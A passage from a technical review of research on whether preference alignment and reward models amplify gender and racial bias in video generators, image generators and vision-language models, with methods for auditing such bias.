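Three image-reading models labelled the person's gender and ethnicity in 16 frames from each video, and a majority vote decided the final label. Three human annotators checked 400 videos, and their majority label matched the automatic one in 99.0% of cases for gender and 83.3% for ethnicity. Excluding the disagreements changed the gender score in this sample only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.863. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the gender results, but the ethnicity results need more caution.

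The table shows the average gender score of each model and the share of men that it implies.

| Video model | Gender score | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.80 | 90.2% |
| Aligned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 95.6% |
| Aligned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61.3% |
| Aligned with PickScore | 0.37 | 68.6% |

Aligning the model with HPSv2.0 amplified its gender skew, while aligning it with HPSv2.1 or PickScore reduced the skew. After these reductions, men were still the majority on average in every ethnic group.

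All three changes are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the tests compare results across the 42 activities, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ from the first. The study also did not include a run of the same 200 steps without a reward. The difference between HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 is therefore better evidence of a reward model's influence than any single change from the starting model.

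### The reward gap does not predict the size of the shift

Cai and colleagues conclude that aligned models largely inherit the direction and magnitude of their bias from the reward model. Their averages support the claim about direction. HPSv2.0 scored images of men higher than images of women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored images of women slightly higher, and each video model shifted toward the gender that its reward model scored higher.

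The claim about magnitude does not hold up. Under the odds formula, the logarithm of the ratio of men to women should change in proportion to the reward gap, as long as β stays the same. A gender score *g* corresponds to log-odds of

$$\log\frac{1+g}{1-g}$$

Cai and colleagues do not report log-odds, but their scores are enough to calculate them:

| Reward model | Reward gap, men minus women (standard deviations) | Change in the log-odds of men |
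|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.86 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −1.75 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −1.44 |

HPSv2.1's gap was about a sixth of HPSv2.0's, yet the resulting shift was twice as large. Cai and colleagues also aligned the video model with a reward model they had deliberately trained to prefer women. This reward model's gap was more than seven times HPSv2.1's, but it changed the log-odds slightly less.

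Within ethnic groups, the reward gap does not even predict the direction. The next table gives the PickScore results, ordered from the group in which PickScore favoured men most to the group in which it favoured women most.

| Group named in the prompt | PickScore's gap, men minus women | Men before alignment | Men after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | +0.15 | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| White | +0.03 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
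| Black | −0.08 | 88.8% | 66.8% |
| Middle Eastern | −0.13 | 90.4% | 67.6% |
| Southeast Asian | −0.22 | 89.7% | 72.7% |
| East Asian | −0.23 | 85.6% | 57.3% |
| Latino | −0.35 | 93.5% | 86.0% |

PickScore gave higher scores to Indian men than to Indian women, but the share of men fell more for Indian people than for any other group. PickScore favoured women most strongly among Latino people, but the share of men fell least for that group.

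The mismatch may have several causes. Cai and colleagues measured the reward gaps on still images from FLUX, and a reward model may score frames from a fast video generator differently. They also expressed the gaps in standard deviations, while training used the raw scores, which may be on different scales.

The training method also matters because it changes the video model in whichever direction raises the score of its current frames fastest, which may not match the average difference between finished pictures of men and women. A reward for something else, such as softer lighting or a particular hairstyle, could also indirectly change the share of women. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

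Auditing a reward model on still images is therefore a poor substitute for auditing the generator after alignment. An auditor who saw PickScore's small average gap would not have expected the share of men to fall by more than 20 points.

### People change less from frame to frame

A generated person's apparent gender or ethnicity can change during a video. Cai and colleagues measured consistency as the percentage of frames whose label matched the label of the whole video. Alignment made the labels more consistent, whichever of the three reward models was used. The table shows the share of videos in which every sampled frame had the same label.

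| Video model | Gender constant | Ethnicity constant |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Aligned with HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Aligned with HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Aligned with PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

The researchers argue that this steadiness makes bias more persistent, because a stereotyped video looks more natural when the person in it stays the same. This concern is reasonable for HPSv2.0, which also increased the male majority. But steadiness is not itself a demographic bias, since viewers normally expect a person to stay the same throughout a video. It also increased with the two reward models that made the gender balance more even.

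Part of the increase may also reflect easier labelling. If alignment makes faces sharper, the image-reading models will label them more consistently, even if the depicted person's appearance is no more consistent than before.

### The ethnicity scores need a different baseline

To test which ethnic groups appear by default, Cai and colleagues used prompts that described the subject only as "a person". Each model made 420 videos, ten for each of the 42 activities. A group's score is its share of the videos minus the share it would have if all groups appeared equally often.

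Under the published definition, that equal share is one seventh, or 14.3%, because there are seven groups. A group that never appears would then get the lowest possible score, −0.143. But the published scores go down to −0.429, so they cannot follow this definition.

The scores make sense if the researchers instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared in each model's videos. Those groups' shares must add up to 100%, so with this baseline their scores should add up to zero, and they do, apart from rounding. Before alignment, for example, four groups appeared, with scores of 0.6405, −0.2381, −0.2333 and −0.1690. Adding the baseline of 0.25 to the first score gives a white share of 89.0%.

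Cai and colleagues do not report the shares in the last two columns of this table, which follow from their scores by this calculation:

| Video model | Published score for white people | Groups that appeared | White share | White videos out of 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0.641 | 4 | 89.0% | 374 |
| Aligned with HPSv2.0 | 0.367 | 2 | 86.7% | 364 |
| Aligned with HPSv2.1 | 0.429 | 2 | 92.9% | 390 |
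| Aligned with PickScore | 0.683 | 5 | 88.3% | 371 |

With HPSv2.1, the white share rose by almost four percentage points, and the number of videos showing Black people fell from five to none. Cai and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in balance for white and Black people because the published score for white people fell by 0.21. The score fell only because fewer groups appeared, which raised the baseline from 25% to 50%.

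The paper's diversity index fell from 14.3% to 9.8% with HPSv2.1, which supports this reading. The index is the chance that two randomly chosen videos of the same activity show different ethnic groups, so it needs no baseline. Scores in the paper's appendix use other baselines but give almost the same white shares, about 89%, 87%, 93% and 89%.

None of these changes is large. The increase with HPSv2.1 is 16 videos, which is close to what chance could produce, and the change in the diversity index is not statistically significant for any of the reward models. Human annotators also disagreed with about one in six ethnicity labels. The videos showed mostly white people before and after alignment, but there is no strong evidence that alignment changed the share of white people.

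### Distillation can change who appears

Cai and colleagues also compared two existing pairs of video generators, each with a base model and an aligned version. These models are closer to what users encounter, but it is harder to tell what caused the differences within each pair.

| Pair | Men before | Men after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope → InstructVideo | 74.1% | 76.5% | 0.11 |
| VideoCrafter2 → T2V-Turbo | 87.9% | 91.5% | 0.009 |

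InstructVideo used HPSv2.0, the same reward model that clearly increased the male majority in the controlled experiment. In InstructVideo, the average increase was small and not statistically significant, though the increases for Black and Indian people were significant.

T2V-Turbo differs from VideoCrafter2 in distillation as well as alignment. Distillation trains a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what a slower one does in many. The share of men was 90.2% for VCM-VC2, a distilled version of VideoCrafter2 without the reward training, which puts it between the other two models. Distillation may therefore account for 2.3 percentage points of the 3.6-point difference between them, and the rewards for only 1.3.

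T2V-Turbo's rewards also included HPSv2.1, which reduced the share of men to 61.3% when Cai and colleagues used it alone. T2V-Turbo combined HPSv2.1 with two models that score how well a video matches its prompt, and the share of men did not fall. A result for one reward model therefore may not apply when developers combine it with others or change the training procedure.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, tested distillation in image generators directly. They gave the same prompts to a slow model and a faster model distilled from it, then used an image-reading model to compare how each filled in details the prompts left unspecified. Most of their tests concerned attributes such as colour. For example, both models may produce convincing cars, but one may make more of them grey.

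A smaller test used 32 prompts about occupations, with 64 images per prompt from each model. The gender column below gives the change in gender bias. Positive numbers mean the faster model was more biased than the slower one.

| Faster model | Change in gender bias (95% interval) | Change in skin tones (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | +0.070 (0.035 to 0.113) | 0.111 (0.072 to 0.152) |
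| LCM, from Stable Diffusion XL | +0.001 (−0.030 to 0.036) | 0.038 (0.008 to 0.069) |
| SDXL-Lightning | +0.001 (−0.031 to 0.039) | 0.016 (−0.008 to 0.040) |
| LCM, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.026 (−0.048 to −0.003) | |

The skin-tone column uses a distance between the two models' outputs. If *P*<sub>slow</sub>(*k*) and *P*<sub>fast</sub>(*k*) are the shares of images in skin-tone category *k*, the distance is

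$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left|P_{\text{slow}}(k)-P_{\text{fast}}(k)\right|$$

The distance is zero if both models show each category at the same rate and one if they have no category in common. Yin and colleagues subtracted the distance expected from random sampling alone. The result measures how much the mix of skin tones changed, but not whether it became lighter or darker.

Distillation increased gender bias in one model, left it about the same in two and slightly reduced it in another. Yin and colleagues caution that these results do not show that distillation generally amplifies bias. Still, a difference in bias between a slow base model and a fast aligned one could come from distillation rather than alignment.

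Cai and colleagues' experiment with three reward models avoids this problem because the starting model was already distilled. The problem remains in comparisons between successive releases. In Gupta and Brown's audit, the share of people who appeared white rose from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium, but alignment may not be the cause.

### Optimising an image without retraining the generator

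Reward models can also influence images without changing the generator. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the starting noise so that the finished picture gets a higher reward. For noise ε, prompt *p*, generator *G* and reward model *R*, each step is

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\eta\,\nabla_{\varepsilon_t}\left[K(\varepsilon_t)+\lambda R\big(G(\varepsilon_t,p),p\big)\right]$$

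Here η is the step size, *K* is a regularisation term on the noise, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The researchers applied 100 such steps to pictures from three fast generators, SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α.

The researchers wanted to know whether this process would change a person's apparent race when the prompt did not mention it. These generators rarely produce certain groups by default, so they first searched for starting noise that did, such as noise that produced an Asian woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, and then optimised the pictures with each reward model.

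Many people who initially appeared Asian, Black or Latino appeared white afterwards:

| Reward model | Non-white pictures that became white |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures of white people overwhelmingly continued to show white people. More than 39% of the pictures of women changed to show men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

This result could have arisen because the starting noise was unusual by design, and any large change to it might return the picture to the generator's default, which is often a white person. To test the role of the reward, the researchers also minimised the score instead of maximising it. Non-white people then kept their apparent race more often, and with HPS and ImageReward some people from other groups came to appear Black. This suggests that the rewards themselves pushed the pictures towards white people,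 although a return to the default may have added to the effect.

Some of the difference between the percentages could come from how strongly each reward changed the pictures, so they do not cleanly rank the reward models. The researchers used ReNO's standard settings, in which the reward weight λ is 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. Because the raw scores have different scales, these weights do not mean that HPS had 500 times the influence of CLIP.

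The results also don't carry over directly to the video experiments. If HPS had changed 89.2% of the non-white people in Cai and colleagues' videos to white and left everyone else unchanged, the white share would have risen from 89.0% to 98.8%. Instead, it fell to 86.7% with HPSv2.0 and rose to 92.9% with HPSv2.1. Noise optimisation pushes each picture hard towards a higher score, while a short training run changes the generator as a whole and also trains it on ordinary videos.

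### How far can the race classifier be trusted?

Abdel Magid and colleagues used CLIP to classify the apparent race and gender of generated people. They took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP vectors for each of eight race and gender combinations. They then gave each generated picture the label of the closest average.

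This method has the advantage of using categories that real people chose for themselves. But a CLIP vector also encodes the background, lighting and clothes, and the generated pictures show people at work rather than in standard portraits. If optimisation makes a picture brighter or more polished, its vector could move closer to the white average even if the person's face hardly changes.

The classifier also relies on CLIP, as do some of the systems under test. CLIP is one of the rewards, and HPS, another reward, is a further-trained version of CLIP. Optimising the noise for either could change features that affect CLIP's output but that a human viewer would barely notice.

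The starting pictures have a related problem, because the search for suitable noise used another CLIP model to bring each picture closer to the target group. Some pictures may therefore have matched that group more clearly in CLIP's vectors than to a human viewer, and such a match could be easy to lose. The search also worked better for some groups than for others, so the groups differed in size and the averages depend partly on their relative sizes.

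These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole effect, because the published examples include visible changes in people's apparent race. A second study, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), found a similar change with a different classifier. It used PickScore to retrain a generator of celebrity-style faces, then compared 1,000 faces generated from the same noise before and after training. According to a classifier trained on FairFace, the demographically balanced set of photographs, non-white faces commonly became white.

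That experiment changed the generator's weights, so it is also closer to ordinary preference alignment. But it tested only one generator, which makes only faces. PickScore barely changed the share of white people in Cai and colleagues' videos, so the effect does not appear in every generator. Human labels for the pictures before and after optimisation would give a better estimate of the effect's size.

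### Sexualised images of women

A reward model can also change how people look without changing which groups appear. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this using prompts for full-body photographs. The prompts specified a gender, often with a race and an everyday situation such as holding a book or riding a bike. None included a request for sexual content.

They measured the result in two ways. An automatic classifier rated each image as neutral or as having a low, medium or high level of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the researchers counted everything above neutral. They also calculated how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face:

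$$\text{skin exposure}=\frac{\text{body skin}}{\text{body skin}+\text{face}+\text{clothes}+\text{hair}}$$

Each term is an area in the image. Portraits would otherwise get high scores merely because a face fills most of the picture.

PickScore produced the largest increases. The share of images above neutral rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in that share was 25 points, with PixArt-α. In some examples, a clothed woman gradually lost her clothes or took up a sexualised pose as the score rose. ImageReward and a separate model of aesthetic quality showed a similar gender difference with SD-Turbo.

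The classifier might flag a woman more readily than a man in the same clothes. That would exaggerate the difference in the first measure but not affect the second, which depends only on visible areas of the body. Because the two measures agree, the difference is more likely to be real.

The source of the preference is less clear. PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users who wrote their own prompts, and some of them may have wanted sexual images. This training could have led PickScore to favor sexual images even for prompts that have nothing to do with sex. The experiment does not distinguish the effect of these choices from the effect of associations that PickScore inherited from CLIP.

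PickScore also reduced the male majority in Cai and colleagues' videos. A developer who measured only the share of women would have counted that as an improvement, so an audit of an aligned generator also needs to examine how it depicts women.

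## Does preference alignment amplify bias in models that answer questions about images?

There is little direct evidence on this question. A good test would compare a model's answers to the same questions about the same pictures immediately before and after preference alignment, but very few published comparisons come close to this. Their results are mixed, and some depend on how often a model refuses to answer. Researchers have studied text-only language models more thoroughly and found that preference alignment often leaves their existing biases largely in place, though it can make what they write about some groups more negative.

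Comparing an aligned model with its pretrained version is not enough, because the instruction tuning in between can also change a model's bias.

### Comparisons that use images

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, come closest to such a test. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-reading model, with versions that had gone through further training:

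- RLAIF-V used preference alignment to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the picture does not support. Another AI model supplied the feedback.
- SPA-VL used DPO on a safety dataset of more than 90,000 examples.
- VLGuard used no preference pairs. It trained the model to imitate safe answers, most of them refusals.

Each model received two fairness scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The stereotype score includes tests of whether a model agrees with stereotyped statements. The bias and preference score includes tests of whether a model states a preference between two options and how it judges people's professional competence.

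| Model | Stereotype score | Bias and preference score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.6 | 38.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| SPA-VL | 83.1 | 72.4 |
| VLGuard | 86.0 | 82.6 |

Of the two forms of preference alignment, DPO for safety raised both scores. Training against hallucinations did not change the stereotype score and did not lower the other score.

However, models earn part of their fairness scores by refusing to answer. In one test, a model sees two options as pictures and passes by declining to choose. A model trained on VLGuard's data passed 100% of the time, while one trained to imitate 2,000 of SPA-VL's preferred answers passed 4.2%. RLAIF-V's score for protecting private information also rose, from 26.8 to 64.8, which suggests that it refused more often in general. The higher fairness scores may reflect more refusals rather than weaker stereotypes. Telling these apart requires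 tests that work despite refusals, such as those in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GenderBias-VL*, used a more direct measure. They generated pictures of people at work and edited each one to change the person's perceived gender. The model had to choose between two similar occupations, one held mostly by men in the US and one held mostly by women, such as pilot and flight attendant. For each pair of occupations, the bias is

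$$B=\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P_m(\text{man})-P_m(\text{woman})\big)-\big(P_f(\text{man})-P_f(\text{woman})\big)\Big]$$

*P*<sub>m</sub>(man) is the average probability of the correct answer when a man appears in the mostly male occupation, and *P*<sub>f</sub>(man) is the same for the mostly female one. A positive *B* means the model recognises pilots more readily when they are men and flight attendants more readily when they are women. The overall score is the average absolute value of *B* across 486 pairs.

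The study compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with LLaVA-RLHF, a model aligned with human feedback. In some versions of the test, the question also included the person's gender.

| What changes between man and woman | LLaVA-1.5-13B | LLaVA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and question | 2.91 | 4.15 |
| Picture only | 2.55 | 3.01 |
| Question only | 1.65 | 3.61 |

LLaVA-RLHF was more biased in every version, and the difference was largest when only the wording changed. Xiao and colleagues conjecture that human feedback may have contributed.

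This is weak evidence for an effect of alignment, because the two models are not versions of each other. LLaVA-RLHF came out before LLaVA-1.5 and started from a different instruction-tuned model. It was also more accurate (63.0% against 59.1%), and more accurate models tended to show more bias on this test, where a model that guesses at random would show none. Across the 13 tested models not named for their use of human feedback, each additional point of accuracy was associated with about 0.17 points more bias. At that rate, the difference in accuracy would predict about 0.7 points of the 1.24-point difference in bias in the first row.

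RLHF-V, which was trained on human feedback about hallucinations, was the most biased of the 15 open models. The comparison did not include its starting model, so the result can't show whether the feedback increased its bias. On the tests by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-RLHF scored 69.5 for stereotypes and 39.1 for bias and preference, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which scored 67.8 and 39.5.

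Reinforcement learning can change an image-reading model's results on bias tests when the reward targets them. In *FairReason*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two such models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several answers to each question and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. On questions about social bias, the models' scores rose from 0.35 and 0.38 to 0.54, where higher is better. But the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and the reward followed fixed rules rather than human preferences.

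### Dialect and race in Llama 3

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) includes a vision-language model, but its experiments comparing bias before and after alignment use only text. The paper studies bias against African Americans in Meta's Llama 3 8B. It distinguishes overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a person's race, from covert bias, which appears when only the person's dialect suggests their race.

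To measure covert bias, they placed tweets in African American English in prompts such as "He says '...'. He is". They then compared the probability of a trait, such as "lazy", with its probability after the same message in Standard American English. With *x*<sub>i</sub> and *y*<sub>i</sub> as the two versions of prompt *i*, the association score for trait *t* is

$$q(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

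A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. A second covert test used tweets whose meanings did not match. The overt test used words such as "Black" and "White" instead of dialect. The researchers repeated the tests with occupations in place of traits.

They applied DPO, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) to Llama 3, using Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Like DPO, ORPO trains on preference pairs, but it needs no reference model. RLOO generates new answers and scores them with a reward model.

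Before alignment, the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. All three methods left this covert pattern largely intact, while overt associations changed more. Training for longer, using other preference datasets or starting from a different model, Mistral 7B, also changed the covert pattern little. In the test with unmatched tweets, almost every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

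The researchers then tested whether supervised instruction tuning before DPO made a difference. The table gives the average change in the trait scores and its standard deviation.

| Test | DPO without instruction tuning | DPO after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, matched meaning | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
| Covert, unmatched meaning | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Overt | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |

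A change of 0.175 means that a typical trait became about 19% more likely after African American English, relative to Standard American English. Because the average combines favourable and unfavourable traits, it does not show whether bias improved or worsened. But the changes were generally smaller and more uniform after instruction tuning, so Barnhart and colleagues conclude that this stage "calcifies" a model's biases. They trained only a small set of added parameters, and training the whole model might change the associations more.

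Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had trained much more extensively, had a flatter covert pattern, but it associated most traits with Standard American English. The researchers see this as replacing one bias with another, though it may only mean that the model was less likely to use any of the listed words after text in African American English.

The multimodal extension used Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. Its covert test used only text, and the results closely resembled those for Llama 3. The overt test paired Standard American English with photographs of Black or white people, half of them men and half women. In this test the pattern reversed, and the model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits more with white people.

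The researchers did not align this model themselves or compare it before and after alignment, and they used fewer samples and prompts than in the text experiments. The extension shows that text and pictures can reveal opposite associations in the same model, but it provides no evidence about how preference alignment affects those associations.

### Other text models at successive stages

*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues, 2024) tested models for bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people. Each prompt gave a person's name and gender identity, as in "Alex is genderfluid", and a classifier judged whether the model's continuation portrayed that person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often this happened for gender-diverse people than for men and women.

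| Model | Pretrained | DPO only | Instruction tuning only | Instruction tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

Without instruction tuning, DPO reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B, and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. After instruction tuning, DPO added about three points to the gap in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B but made little difference in the other two models. In Llama 13B, most of the increase had already occurred during instruction tuning.

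Ovalle and colleagues suggest one reason. Preference datasets can include insults or other harmful content to demonstrate how a model should refuse. DPO trains the model on both the preferred and the rejected answer, but instruction tuning on the same data uses only the preferred one, so the model can't learn from the contrast between them.

In some cases, the change was severe. For one prompt, the probability of a negative continuation from Llama 13B rose from 5% to over 90% after DPO. Many of the new continuations described fear and hardship. A classifier may count a sympathetic account of discrimination as negative, so the scores do not measure hostility alone. But the researchers calculated the rewards implied by the DPO models' probabilities and found that these rewards could reinforce stigma, including the stereotype that gender-diverse people are mentally unstable. Common bias benchmarks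 can miss such problems because they focus mainly on men and women.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found much less change. They examined over 780 checkpoints, or copies of models saved at different points in training. For three sizes of the language model OLMo 2, the checkpoints covered pretraining, instruction tuning, DPO and later reinforcement learning. The main tests measured how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a matching sentence that contradicted the stereotype.

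In the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills. Overall bias scores then stayed almost flat, including after DPO, though a few types of bias shifted slightly. In experiments on the models' internal activity, later training largely preserved the patterns behind these biases. Most of the 780 checkpoints came from pretraining, so the evidence about DPO is more limited than that total suggests.

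In an earlier study of the first OLMo model, *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated over three million texts about 220 occupations. The pretrained model underrepresented women even more than its training data did. The instruction-tuned and DPO versions included women more often but still followed gender stereotypes about jobs.

This improvement can't be attributed to preference alignment, because the pretrained model received unfinished sentences while the tuned models received questions. The researchers also discarded texts that mentioned both genders or neither, so a tuned model that usually wrote "they" would be judged on only a small part of its output.

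A study of reasoning models appears to show a large increase. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. With ordinary prompts, 14.40% of answers from models trained with GRPO were stereotyped, compared with 4.91% for instruction-tuned models. The results for the individual models are less alarming:

| GRPO model | Instruction-tuned comparison | GRPO model's result |
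|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 16.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepCoder, 14 billion | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The increase in the average comes entirely from DeepScaleR, and even there GRPO may not be the main cause. DeepScaleR's developers started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and that starting model already gave stereotyped answers 39% of the time on the same test. By this comparison, GRPO added only about four percentage points.

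Other prompts told the models to ignore content policies. When these prompts named no group, all three GRPO models gave stereotyped answers 5 to 17 percentage points more often than their comparison models. When the prompts told the models to hate a particular group, the rate rose by 15 and 17 points in the two smaller models but fell from 65% to 57% in DeepCoder. However, these results come from training that rewarded correct reasoning, which is different from preference alignment.

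### Why the findings differ

The measures differ in what they can detect. Suppose a pretrained model gives a stereotyped sentence 55% of the probability and its counterpart 45%, and alignment shifts these to 95% and 5%. A test that only records which sentence is more probable would show no change, but a user would see the stereotype far more often. This could partly explain why Yahia and colleagues found stable scores while studies of generated text sometimes found large shifts.

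There is some evidence for this kind of sharpening. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced Anthropic's preference data, found that large aligned models had gender biases very similar to those of ordinary language models at a lower temperature, which makes probable outputs even more probable. In the same study, alignment made text about all racial and religious groups more positive, but it was hard to tell whether the differences between groups had changed.

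The same change can also look like more bias under one definition and less under another. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) measured language models against both equal treatment and real-world statistics. After RLHF, Qwen models moved further from equal treatment, partly because they gave more answers that contradicted stereotypes.

An average over many groups can hide changes that affect one of them. In one experiment by Yahia and colleagues, models that differed only in their random starting conditions varied by 3.9 points in overall bias but by 19.4 points in bias about physical appearance. Groups that rarely appear in preference data may be especially hard to monitor. Of the three preference datasets Ovalle and colleagues examined, one had only 12 examples that used common terms for transgender and non-binary people, and another had 250.

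The training signals also differ. Preference data on harmlessness may reward a model for rejecting a stereotype, while a reward for correct mathematics does not. Training on mathematics could therefore weaken a model's earlier tendency to reject stereotypes, even if it never rewards a biased answer.

### Do the text results apply to image-reading models?

There is good reason to expect some similarity with text-only models, because an image-reading model generates its answers with a language model. Xiao and colleagues found that changing gender in the picture and changing it in the question produced similar biases across occupations, with an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation with the biases of the models' image encoders was only 0.26. This suggests that much of the bias comes from the language model, so associations that survive alignment in text could also affect answers about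 pictures.

But preference data for vision-language models often target hallucinations rather than harmful language. Training on such data could reduce bias if annotators reject unsupported guesses about people, such as calling a woman in a hospital a nurse when nothing in the picture shows her job. It could also increase bias if the model learns to rely more on text than on the picture. RLAIF-V's stereotype score did not change, which supports neither prediction, but this result comes from one model and a test that mixes several kinds of behaviour.

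Adding a picture can also weaken behaviour that a model shows in text. Zhang and colleagues asked models to reveal private information from earlier in a conversation. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of the time with text alone, 26% with an unrelated picture and only 1.5% with a relevant one. The test measured privacy, not demographic bias, but a model that rejects stereotypes in text could fail in the same way when it is shown a person's face.

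## How can an audit isolate the effect of perceived race or gender?

Suppose a vision-language model describes the women in a photo collection as better cooks than the men. If more of the women are standing in kitchens, the model may be responding to the setting rather than to perceived gender. To separate the two, an audit needs pictures that differ in perceived gender and in as little else as possible.

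### What ordinary photographs mix together

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of real photographs that auditors use to measure gender bias. They trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from limited information. A classifier given only a list of the objects in the picture was right 71 to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One that saw the background with the person blacked out was right 58 to 66% of the time. Lighting revealed almost nothing about gender in three of the four collections.

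The researchers then altered the photographs slightly and asked image-reading models the same 81 questions, such as "Is this person selfish?" Their bias score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women. The table shows three examples with the mildest version of each change.

| Model and photographs | Original | 10% of objects masked | Background blurred | Brightness changed |
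|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | −1.13 | −1.48 | −3.01 | −1.14 |
| Qwen2-VL, FACET | +0.65 | +0.92 | +1.32 | +0.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | −3.69 | −3.22 | −3.88 | −3.57 |

Blurring the background changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 166%, but that is less than two percentage points. The relative changes look large partly because the original gaps are small. Each score also combines all 81 questions, so a gap towards men on one question can cancel a gap towards women on another.

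Small shifts can still change which model looks best. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap of the five models compared on FACET, but the second largest after the researchers masked 30% of the objects. The original ranking was easy to change because the three lowest scores were close together, at 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72.

The experiment shows that the scores depend on the setting, but it does not show which score is correct. Blurring the background made the first two gaps larger, so the setting may have been hiding a difference rather than creating one. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing every bias score with a measure of how much it varies under such changes. They chose not to alter the photographs with an image generator because generators add their own biases.

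### Generating matched sets

Counterfactual images, however, usually do come from a generator. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, built the largest such collection of its time in four steps:

1. They wrote sets of captions that differ only in the group named, such as "an Asian female doctor" and "a Black male doctor". The captions cover 260 occupations.
2. Stable Diffusion generated the pictures in a set together. The pictures shared attention maps, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the image, so pose and background stayed similar.
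3. The researchers made 100 versions of each set and varied how much the pictures shared, because some changes to a person need a looser match than others.
4. Filters removed pictures that did not fit their captions or each other, sexual content, and sets in which CLIP could not detect the intended group.

This left 170,832 pictures. Each set for race and gender has 12 pictures, covering six racial groups and two genders. In a manual check of 100 such sets, 97.5% of the pictures matched their captions.

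To test an encoder, the researchers searched all the pictures of an occupation with a neutral phrase such as "a doctor" and took the 12 best matches. If every group is equally likely to appear, each has a fair share of one picture in 12. The skew score is

$$\text{MaxSkew}=\max_g\,\log\frac{\text{share of group }g\text{ in the results}}{\text{fair share of group }g}$$

On a fifth of the occupations, CLIP averaged 1.02, which corresponds to the most common group filling about three of the 12 places. Another encoder, ALIP, averaged 1.40, which corresponds to about four. Chance rarely gives every group exactly one place, so 12 pictures drawn at random from a large balanced pool would also average about 1.0. CLIP's average alone therefore does not suggest real preferences, although ALIP's higher average does.

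PAIRS, the source of the dentist question, is a smaller image set for testing image-reading models. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the image generator Midjourney to make 50 ambiguous scenes. For example, a person in hospital scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and a person opening a window could be the homeowner or a burglar. Each scene has four versions, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman.

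An unbiased model can respond to such a picture either by saying that it does not settle the question or by choosing an answer from other clues, provided it gives the same answer for all four versions. Fraser and Kiritchenko scored each choice of the mostly male occupation as 1, the mostly female one as −1, and anything else as 0. All four models they tested scored significantly higher for men than for women.

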